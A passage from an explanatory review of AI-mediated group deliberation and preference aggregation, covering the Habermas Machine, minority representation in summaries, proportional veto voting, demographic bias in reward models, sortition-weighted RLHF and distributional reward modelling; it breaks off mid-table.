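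Like the reward models discussed earlier, the ranking model learned from pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. But it also takes the participant's written opinion as input, so it can score the same draft differently for different people.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay from the same team, attributes most of the statements' support to the simulated election. It also acknowledges that the ranking model may misread people who write in non-standard English, and that the original design did nothing to make the drafts diverse beyond excluding exact duplicates. The essay suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, which would also let an auditor directly check the first vote.

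### Measuring the minority's weight

Tessler and colleagues checked the group statements to see how much influence minorities had. They used a text encoder, which turns a passage into a long list of numbers, to place every opinion and group statement on an axis running from a sentence that agreed with the proposal to one that disagreed. They then calculated which weighted mix of the participants' positions best matched the group statement's position, and added up the weights of the people in the minority.

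If everyone in the majority is at 1 on the axis and everyone in the minority is at 0, a group statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, and a statement at 0.64 gives it a weight of 0.36.

In the experiments, minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their average weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appealed to the majority, which led the minority to write critiques that pulled the revision towards its side. Participants overall still preferred the revised statements to the first ones 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, groups also preferred revisions that took account of their critiques to revisions that ignored them.

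Whether 0.36 is too much depends on how fairness is defined. *WARP* (2026), a paper on summarising community opinions, tried different definitions in its instructions to AI judges. One version gives the judge the true distribution of opinion and describes equal weight for a 10% minority and a 70% majority as misleading. By that standard, the first statements were about right and the revised ones overcorrected. Someone who thinks a joint statement should protect the people most likely to be outvoted would prefer the revised ones.

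### What a position on one axis can miss

A person's position on the axis correlated with their own rating of the proposal at 0.64. The axis therefore captures which side a text takes fairly well, but it accounts for only about 41% of the variation in those ratings.

It also captures little about people's reasons. Suppose three people want to lower the voting age because 16-year-olds can pay tax, and two oppose it because they think parents would influence the vote. One statement might support the change and set out the objection in full. Another might support it weakly and never mention parents. Both could have the same position on the axis, although only the first includes the reason two people disagreed. The axis also cannot detect a minority whose members agree with everyone else about the proposal but for unusual reasons.

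Other automatic measures have similar gaps. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research in which summaries suppressed minority views but stayed close in overall meaning to the original text. The weights are also averages, so the minority could have had almost no influence in some groups even with an average of 0.29.

Human judgements give a more modest picture of how the machine treats minorities. In each of 75 groups of six, Tessler and colleagues randomly chose one member as a mediator, trained them, and offered them a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. The other five preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even after adjustment for length. This result does not settle whether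 minorities get their share, because a statement can win most of the votes by pleasing the majority.

A group of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective than the mediators' statements. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. The mediators were not professionals, so the comparison shows that the machine did at least as well as motivated amateurs.

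### Opinions moved towards the majority

Participants rated their positions before and after the discussions. The gap between the shares of a group on each side grew by about eight percentage points. In the first of three main experiments, the share of groups that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Members started out divided in 77% of rounds. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20% to 26%, so opinion moved more often towards the majority. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because random changes of mind would more often shrink a majority, which has more members who could leave.

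Participants who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, so the mediated statements probably contributed to the change. The cause may be mediation in general, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won.

Tessler and colleagues also checked whether groups moved towards the majority because people had seen too many statements that favoured it. They found no link between the share of such statements in a group and the group's movement. But this check used the same agree-disagree axis, so it could not detect a statement that was in the middle of the axis but made one side's arguments sound better.

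The test for political bias has the same limit. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, separate groups tended to move in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The measured slant of the statements did not significantly predict these changes.

### Is agreement the right goal?

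Critics dispute whether this convergence counts as a success. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. In his view, disagreement and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values. He points out that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. People may also examine a statement less critically if they assume a machine is neutral, which could turn the system into a "consensus machine".

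*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two further objections. Volpe argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus, so a system named after him that optimises for consensus misrepresents his view. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target of optimisation and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

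Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of a single view, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that common ground can take the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y", and that the statements are non-binding proposals for further discussion. It concedes that written exchanges through a machine lack the trust and empathy that can develop face to face, and says researchers still need to find out whether a lasting decision requires them. In surveys, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

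The surveys partly address the worry about pressure, but they do not show how participants felt about each other, so Sætra's point about respect and trust stands. The broader reply is convincing for statements that report a disagreement. However, the machine was trained to maximise endorsement, and people may endorse a statement because it describes their objection accurately or because it avoids the subject. The endorsement score doesn't show which, so an auditor would have to read the statements alongside the original opinions.

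According to the essay, the voting rule is the part of the design where developers can most openly decide how much to protect minorities. They could replace the Schulze method with a rule that gives minorities more influence, without retraining either model.

### A veto for every group

The Schulze method lets a slim majority override everyone else, and the minority influence that Tessler and colleagues measured holds only on average. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a guarantee for every group of participants, based on an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in the early 1980s.

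Under this proposal, a group that makes up a share s of the participants can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of other statements to it, and that set contains more than a share 1 − s of all the statements. A group of 30%, for example, needs a set of more than 70% of the statements. The statements that no group can block form the proportional veto core.

In the five-person example, three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. The Schulze method selects A, the Condorcet winner. But the two people who rank A last can block it, because they prefer both B and C, which are two-thirds of the options, and a group of two-fifths needs more than 60%. All five people can block C, because they all prefer B. The three people who prefer A to B cannot block B, because A is a third of the options and they need more than 40%. B is therefore the only option in the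 core.

The result depends on which statements are available. If the drafting model produces a second version of A, the majority prefers half of the options to B and can block B, so a version of A wins. Chooi and colleagues consider this dependence useful. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority likes the insult best. The Schulze method selects the insult no matter how many neutral drafts there are. Under the veto rule, any group larger than 1% that prefers all the neutral statements can block the insult. But the model's mix of drafts then determines how much blocking power each group has, so participants would need to find that mix acceptable.

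Checking every possible group would be impractical, but Chooi and colleagues proved that a simple procedure is very likely to find a statement that meets a slightly relaxed version of the guarantee. The procedure draws a sample of statements, picks a participant at random, and removes the statement that person likes least. It repeats this with another randomly chosen participant until one statement is left. The sample size depends on how much the guarantee is relaxed and how certain the result has to be, not on the size of the population.

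The experiments compared several methods on electorates of 100 AI-simulated voters with 100 statements. Each method had access to only a sample of 20 voters and, in most cases, 20 statements. The table shows how many percentage points the threshold for blocking would have to rise, on average, before nobody could block the chosen statement. Zero means the statement meets the original guarantee.

| Method | Abortion | Healthcare |
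|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Schulze method | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| Most first choices | 8.65 | 1.58 |
| GPT writes a statement, knowing only the topic | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| GPT writes a statement, knowing 20 statements and the voters' rankings | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 0.82 |

The Schulze method did worse than the veto rule, but even on abortion it fell only about one point short of the guarantee. The theoretical objection is sound, although it made little difference on average in these simulations.

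Statements written by GPT did much worse when the simulated voters were all conservative. On abortion, the average score for a statement GPT wrote when given only the topic rose from 1.03 to 27.75 points. A statement would score that if, for example, the whole electorate preferred about 28% of the available statements to it. Giving GPT descriptions of the voters helped the most, but its averages were still about ten times those of the veto rule, which stayed close to zero. Chooi and colleagues had predicted this weakness because developers train such models to suit the general population. A chatbot that seems to write balanced statements elsewhere could therefore write a poor one for a local group whose views differ from the national average.

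People also seem to notice the difference between majority rule and more flexible methods. In Waterschoot and colleagues' restaurant study, described earlier, participants rated recommendations for groups with a minority as more satisfying when the trained model chose the rule than when the majority's choice won.

### Summaries of hundreds of opinions

Public consultations can involve thousands of people, and organisers may ask a chatbot to summarise the responses. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests this use with a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tariffs, tipping and refugees. Five language models then produced 750 summaries, each covering 10 to 300 opinions.

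Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on a question, rated one summary and compared it with another. They judged how well it represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

General-purpose AI models were poor substitutes for these human judges. Given the same instructions, they produced scores that never correlated above 0.4 with people's scores on any of the four questions. The researchers therefore trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 80% of the human judgements. On the remaining 20%, its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same comparison. Only one person judged each item, so some of the remaining mismatch probably reflects differences between people. DeliberationJudge also had the advantage of learning from judgements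 about the same ten questions.

The researchers used this judge to score summaries from 18 models. The averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off.

To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than they represented everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. On the original five-point rating scale, these gaps are about 0.6 and 0.2 points. The larger gap is slightly more than the difference in average score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

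The gap appears consistently across models, which is good evidence of a pattern, but its size is less certain. The study measures the gap using the trained judge's predictions, and the judge may be less accurate for unusual opinions, which were rarer in its training data. People can also be wrong about whether most others disagree with them. The study has no human-written summaries for comparison, so it cannot show that people would do better.

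One possible remedy is to have the model count how often each opinion occurs before it writes the summary. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, this can improve larger models' coverage of minority opinions but works less consistently for smaller models, which may struggle with the counting. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) favour large-scale AI-assisted deliberation but consider minority views hard to preserve in summaries, partly because such views are often scarce in the models' training data.

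### Why the two findings can both hold

The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their proportional weight, but the summaries in DeliberationBank represented minorities less well than others. The studies measured different things, so these results are compatible.

If the majority is at 1 on the axis, the minority is at 0 and the statement is at 0.71, the statement gives the minority exactly its share. But it is 0.71 away from each person in the minority and only 0.29 away from each person in the majority. People in the minority would reasonably give it a lower score when asked how well it reflects their perspective. A gap like the one in DeliberationBank can therefore appear even when a summary is proportional. To find out whether minorities got less than their share, an auditor would also have to measure how much of the summary reflects minority views.

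The number of opinions may also matter. In a group of five, a minority of one or two people supplies 20% to 40% of the text, so a drafting model is unlikely to overlook it. Among 1,000 opinions, a rare argument might appear only a few times. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the researchers measured the minority gap only with 1,000 opinions.

The systems also had different tasks. The Habermas Machine predicts each person's reaction, holds a vote and invites critiques. Its revised statements gave minorities the most weight. The models in DeliberationBank received a list of comments and a short request for an overall summary, and no one could vote or object.

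It is not clear whether the Habermas Machine would keep its advantage with larger groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that maximising endorsement among many people could produce short, bland statements. It proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then merging the statements ten at a time, which would let participants inspect the intermediate results. But if a fifth of the participants hold a view and are spread evenly, each table has two of them. If the tables' statements leave that view out, it will not reach the later stages. An auditor would therefore need to check minority representation at every stage. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit on scale, the time people have to read and write, by having AI agents deliberate for them.

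### Publishing several statements

Some methods don't require a single statement. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) studies ways to choose a small set of opinions in the participants' own words. A common standard, justified representation, protects groups that are large enough and share an opinion. If the set has seven places and at least a seventh of the participants all support the same opinion, at least one of them must support something in the set.

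This standard can be too weak, because two very popular opinions might satisfy it on their own, leaving the other five places unconstrained. The paper considers a stricter version in which each selected opinion must represent about the same number of people. Even then, some selected opinions may repeat each other.

An auditor can check such a set of statements more easily than a machine-written summary, because the participants wrote the statements themselves and the standard can be tested by counting supporters. But as Chooi and colleagues point out, a set can protect minorities even if none of its statements is common ground. A group that needs a single text, such as a contract or a joint policy, still has to settle the disagreement.

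## Whose preferences do trained models end up expressing?

The Habermas Machine uses a new set of people's opinions for each statement, whereas training on pooled comparisons produces a single model that then answers everyone. Researchers test whose views that model expresses by giving it survey questions and comparing its answers with those of different groups. This can show which groups' views the model's answers match, but it is much harder to establish why. The labelling pool may have been unrepresentative, the developer may have combined the labels in a way that favoured some people, or the model's answers may already have been closer to one group's views before it was trained on any labels.

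### Turning scores into survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models. Many of the questions came from OpinionQA, a dataset of 493 US survey questions with answers from 60 demographic groups. Reward models score answers instead of choosing them, so Elle paired each question with every possible answer in turn and converted the scores into shares:

share of answer c = exp(r(q, c)) / (sum of exp(r(q, c′)) over all answers c′)

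With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Elle then measured alignment with a group as

alignment = average over questions of (1 − D / D_max)

D is the distance between the model's shares and the group's, and D_max is the largest possible distance. An alignment of 1 means the two distributions are identical. For ordered answers, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share that has to move by the number of steps it moves. For unordered answers, Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order.

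Suppose a model's shares for four ordered answers, from "very good" to "very bad", are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The table compares it with two invented groups, and also shows how a model that scored all four answers equally would do:

| Group | Very good | Fairly good | Fairly bad | Very bad | Alignment with the model | Alignment with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
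| Second | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The model is closer to the first group. But the model with equal scores aligns better with both groups, so high alignment can result from not favoring any answer. The alignment figure also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten keeps the answers in the same order but gives the top answer nearly the whole share.

### Which groups the models match

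Elle also used PRISM, a dataset that links people's ratings of chatbot answers to profiles of the people who gave them. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), its 1,500 participants include samples that match the UK and US censuses, and many of the conversations concern values or controversial topics. The seven models' alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Alignment varied more between models than between groups, which may be partly due to differences in the scale of the scores.

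The order of the groups was more consistent. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models agreed most with people from the American South with less formal education. They also agreed relatively well with people with incomes below $30,000, and least with some religious groups and people with more extreme political ideologies.

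Some of this pattern could come from the measure. A model that scores the answer options fairly evenly will look closer to a group whose members disagree with one another than to a group with strong shared views, whose answers are concentrated on fewer options. Comparing each group's answers with equal scores for every answer option, as in the table, would show how much of the ranking this explains.

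Elle then tried to steer the models towards particular groups by describing a person in the prompt, asking the model to answer as a member of the group, or including a survey question about the trait and its answer. The effect sizes were small, between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target groups better without steering. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had at most 13 billion parameters, so newer ones may respond better.

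Researchers can also compare a model with individual people, as *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) does for content moderation. It calculates what share of each group's annotators are among the quarter of annotators nearest to the model. Men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were consistently the furthest away and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania the nearest when the researchers profiled the models on three other datasets, but the nearest groups varied from model to model when they used the annotators' own dataset. A finding that a model "agrees with" some group may therefore hold only for the material used to test the model.

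### Better reward models are not always less biased

Developers usually choose reward models by their scores on benchmarks such as RewardBench, which tests how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared these scores with measures of social bias across 24 models. Higher RewardBench scores correlated with greater accuracy at recognising safe, moral and ethical answers (0.80) and with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which was not statistically significant and gives no sign that higher-scoring models are less biased about gender.

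An average can hide differences between types of stereotype. Skywork-8B, a highly ranked model, preferred the sentence that went against a stereotype in about 49% of pairs overall, which looks neutral, but the figure was about 36% for gender, 42% for professions, 57% for race and 60% for religion.

The results also varied with the test. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, ArmoRM-8B had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes in one dataset, yet it showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in another. InternLM2-7B preferred the anti-stereotype in 59% of pairs, but in 45% when the prompt included an instruction to continue the passage. An auditor who used only one dataset and one prompt could easily have reported the opposite bias.

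### Changing who does the labelling

The most direct way to test the effect of the labelling pool is to change it and train again. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did this with PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They drew panels of 145 people by sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. Each panel had to approximately match US adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. Among the lotteries that met this requirement, they chose the one that gave the person least likely to be picked the highest chance of selection.

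They trained Llama models with DPO on four versions of the data:

| Version | People | Comparisons | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | Every comparison counts equally |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | Every comparison counts equally |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | Each person counts in proportion to their chance of selection |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | Each member of one panel counts equally |

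Sana and colleagues evaluated the models against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults had helped write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 used these principles to rank the models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times.

The hard panel came first, followed by the US sample, the soft panel and the full pool. With 8 billion parameters, the hard-panel model beat the full-pool model 61.8% of the time, while the soft-panel model beat it 52.0% of the time. The soft panel's lead in average Borda score grew with model size, from 0.038 at 1 billion parameters to 0.045 at 3 billion and 0.076 at 8 billion.

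The 52.0% is the better guide to what representativeness achieved. Sana and colleagues proved that the soft panel's training objective is the average of the hard panel's objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. The hard panel's much larger lead must therefore have some other source, such as a lucky draw or the way training worked on a smaller dataset. Every model received the same number of updates, so the hard-panel model was trained on each comparison about 20 times on average, the US-sample model about 12 times, and the other two only twice. When the researchers shortened training so that the models' parameters changed by similar amounts, the models' ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. This makes extra training a less likely explanation, although the models still differed in how often they were trained on each comparison.

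Even the 52.0% reflects two changes from the full pool. The soft panel corrects for demographics and also stops people who supplied more comparisons from counting for more. Giving each person equal weight without the demographic correction would separate the two effects. The panel was also only partly American, since 56 of its 145 members were in the US sample of PRISM's study.

Reweighting requires data that record who the annotators were. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a newer dataset that covers several countries and includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. In India, for example, men make up 69% of all annotators but 54% of the balanced subset.

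Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained separate models on different groups' ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts, then fine-tuned seven models. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

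GPT-4o-mini scored these results, which makes the findings on emotional awareness harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, so the groups may have understood the term differently. A model could learn one group's understanding well and still score low if GPT-4o-mini's scoring reflected a different one.

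### Changing how the labels are combined

Ali and colleagues also kept the participants the same and changed what they did with disagreement. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with a model that had no fine-tuning:

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
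| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the difference between training on women's and men's ratings, so in this experiment a routine choice about data processing mattered more than the annotators' gender. The poor result for unanimous ratings may reflect a lack of data, because participants disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. But the number of ratings does not explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, since both leave one rating per answer. Lower toxicity does not necessarily mean better representation, and the study did not measure how satisfied each group was with the results.

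The training method can also exaggerate an imbalance in the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed, such as 200 that divide Democrats and Republicans. They built training sets in which the share of examples giving one group's answer ranged from 0% to 100%. They then measured how often the trained model sided with that group, counting only the questions on which it sided with one of the two. If 70% of the examples give Democrats' answers and the model sides with Democrats on more than 70% of those questions, training has amplified the imbalance.

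Preference data that matches the population can still produce a model that under-represents the minority. This happened with all five training sequences the researchers tried. Each began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and most continued with DPO, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or with both. Sequences that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least. The effect remained when the researchers used the full distribution of the model's answers instead of only the most likely one. When the models reasoned before answering, however, their agreement with each group stayed close to its share of the data.

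### Values that predate the labels

In the idealised theorem about the Borda count, the model's starting point has no effect on its final scores, because unlimited comparisons determine all of them. Real datasets, however, leave most possible answers unjudged, and developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model that already has its own tendencies.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They compared the scores the models gave to many one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", which psychologists group under "agency". Models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships,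 such as "love" and "friends", known as "communion". On average, the ten top-scoring answers for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The original language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

To rule out differences in the labels as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical comparisons and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed only during the first third of training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to close most of the gap. Even then, models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two. Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000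 comparisons, though that developer's method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities and may preserve its values too.

These tests show that the same people's labels, combined in the same way, can produce reward models with different values. The tests used one-word answers, so they do not show how large the difference would be in an ordinary conversation. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a similar pattern for racial and religious stereotypes. Benchmark scores were linked to avoiding these stereotypes across models, but not within the same model family, so the choice of base model was the better predictor.

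Earlier stages of a developer's own training can also have lasting effects. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that training on two popular preference datasets barely changed the stances a model had acquired on topics such as abortion during supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues gave models a political leaning and then tried to remove it with balanced data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning worked, but DPO left the models close to where they had started. DPO brought a strongly partisan model back to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers in the new data came from the other side.

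### Do labellers' preferences carry over to other topics?

Audits usually cover topics that the annotators never judged, so the results also depend on how far the annotators' preferences carry over to other topics. Ali and colleagues found no sign that differences between annotator groups carried over from one quality to another. The models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and the models trained on different groups' emotional awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity.

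The general improvement from training did extend beyond the targeted quality. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.083 gained by training on emotional awareness itself. The differences between groups did not detectably carry over, but they were only 0.035 to 0.049 even on the quality the group had rated, so a weaker effect elsewhere would have been hard to detect.

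Liu and colleagues found that models trained on one set of divisive survey questions also moved towards the same group on questions that the training data had not covered. The shift was smaller than on the covered questions, and it levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. The new questions divided the same two groups, so this is evidence that preferences transfer from one political or social issue to another, but not that they transfer from everyday conversation to politics.

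In their second test, they used the partisan models as teachers and trained smaller student models on the teachers' answers to questions about common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. The training data contained no questions about opinions. Even so, students whose teacher favoured one group later agreed with that group more than students whose teacher favoured the other. This happened with all three kinds of task and all three student models, two of which came from different model families than the teacher. A developer could therefore introduce a group's preferences by training on another model's answers, without collecting any labels from that group.

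The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues trained models to take one side on questions chosen because the groups disagreed, whereas the groups in Ali and colleagues' study overlapped a good deal in their ratings. Transfer seems more likely when the original preference is strong, but none of these experiments varied that strength alone.

### Why a mismatch does not identify a faulty rule

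A model cannot fully match every group when the groups disagree. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 90% of one and 10% of the other answer yes to a question. A model that splits its answers evenly between yes and no has an alignment of 0.6 with each group. Moving closer to either group would take it further from the other.

Now suppose the model says yes 80% of the time, which gives it an alignment of 0.9 with the first group and 0.3 with the second. There are several ways this could have happened:

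- The first group supplied seven-eighths of the annotators, and the developer counted everyone equally.
- The groups supplied equal numbers of annotators, but the first group's members each labelled seven times as many comparisons, and the developer pooled them without correcting for this.
- The groups had equal numbers and equal weight, but the model already leaned strongly towards yes and the labels moved it only part of the way.

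A trained model's preferences can differ from the population's because the pool of labelers was biased, because the developer used a faulty rule to combine their labels, or because the base model's own leaning survived training. A biased pool calls for different recruitment or demographic weights, a faulty rule for a better one, and a leftover leaning for more data or a different base model. A survey of the finished model can't distinguish these causes. A close match with the population also doesn't show that the rule was sound, since a biased pool and an opposite leaning in the base model could cancel out.

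To separate the causes, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed, as Ali and colleagues did with the ratings and Christian and colleagues did with the base model. Outsiders can seldom retrain a commercial system, but if its base model is public, they can ask both models the same questions. If the base model was already as far from a group's views as the finished model is, the aggregation rule did not create the gap, although a different rule might have narrowed it.

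## Can the aggregation be inferred well enough to predict it?

An outsider who cannot retrain a system can still compare the preferences it was trained on with its outputs and look for a rule that connects them. How much this can reveal depends on what information the preference data contain.

### Identical comparisons with opposite best answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited pooled comparisons are not always enough to determine which answer has the higher average utility. Their proof uses two answers and two populations, each split in half. Everyone values answer A at 0.

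| Population | Value of B to the first half | Value of B to the second half | Average value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Half the people in each population prefer A and half prefer B, so the comparisons are the same. But B is better on average in the first population and A is better on average in the second, so a method that always gives the same output for the same data must get one of them wrong.

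The proof assumes that people always pick the answer they prefer. If they choose less consistently when they care less, as in the model Gölz and colleagues used, the two populations' choices would differ. B's supporters in the first population would pick it more reliably than its opponents would reject it. Asking people for numerical ratings instead of choices would also help. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on people's reported utilities learns their average, although this requires everyone to report honestly and on the same scale.

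The theorem is a bigger obstacle to judging a system than to predicting it. If an auditor knows what share of people prefer each answer in every pair, they can calculate the Borda count and so predict how an idealised reward model would rank the answers, without knowing how strongly anyone holds those preferences. The auditor still needs each person's own preferences to measure who gains and who loses, as the impact vector does.

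### Predicting a spread of scores

Pooled comparisons can still show that something is missing from the data. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The spread represents how much the answer's value varies with hidden context, such as who is judging it. In one version, each answer a has a mean score μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and the model predicts

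P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the value in the brackets into a probability. For a given difference in means, wider spreads move the prediction closer to 50%. A second version gives each answer a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores, so the distribution of scores does not have to be bell-shaped.

A measure called r² summarises the result for a whole dataset:

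r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers)

r² is 1 if every answer has a spread of zero, and 0.5 if the scores vary as much within answers as the mean scores vary between them.

The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The prompts gave away which criterion applied, because most of those in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. They then trained models on each criterion alone and on the mixture:

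| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, even though the data didn't record which criterion each label was based on. But a single r² value is hard to interpret, because one version gave 0.53 on mixed data and the other gave 0.53 on harmlessness data alone. An auditor would have to train the same kind of model on a comparable dataset labeled by a single, known criterion.

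The predicted spreads can also make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful responses. The researchers collected jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a safe response to each with a harmful one. The ten-score model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time when it used mean scores, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its spread instead lowered the ten-score model's rate to 13.4%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The spreads therefore contain information about where the two criteria conflict.

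### Later work on score distributions

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons do not fully determine the means and standard deviations. The predictions stay the same if the same number is added to every mean, or if all the means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number. These changes also leave r² the same, because it is a ratio of variances. But because the scale is arbitrary, an auditor cannot conclude that an answer with a standard deviation of 2 in one model is more divisive than an answer with a standard deviation of 1 in another.

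Their solution adds two coarse labels to each answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second. If quality is normally distributed, the mean is 1, because half the values lie above it. About 84% of values in a normal distribution lie above the point one standard deviation below the mean, so that point is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

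Fang and colleagues found that this improved reward models on four datasets with frequent disagreement. However, they generated the extra labels with other reward models and with language models acting as judges. The scale therefore depends on how those models rate quality, so an auditor who wants to measure disagreement between people should collect the threshold labels from people.

A mean and a standard deviation also cannot distinguish an answer that divides people into two camps from one that gets a wide range of reactions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that can predict distributions with several peaks. It predicted multiple peaks more often for examples that human annotators strongly disagreed on. Such distributions describe a divided group better, but they don't establish why the annotators disagreed.

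### What disagreement can mean

Siththaranjan and colleagues count careless or inconsistent judgement as a kind of hidden context, so a low r² could come from annotators with opposing values or from annotators who were guessing. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse what extra data would separate these cases. Suppose annotators split evenly between two answers. The table gives three possible explanations:

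| Explanation | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | People decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
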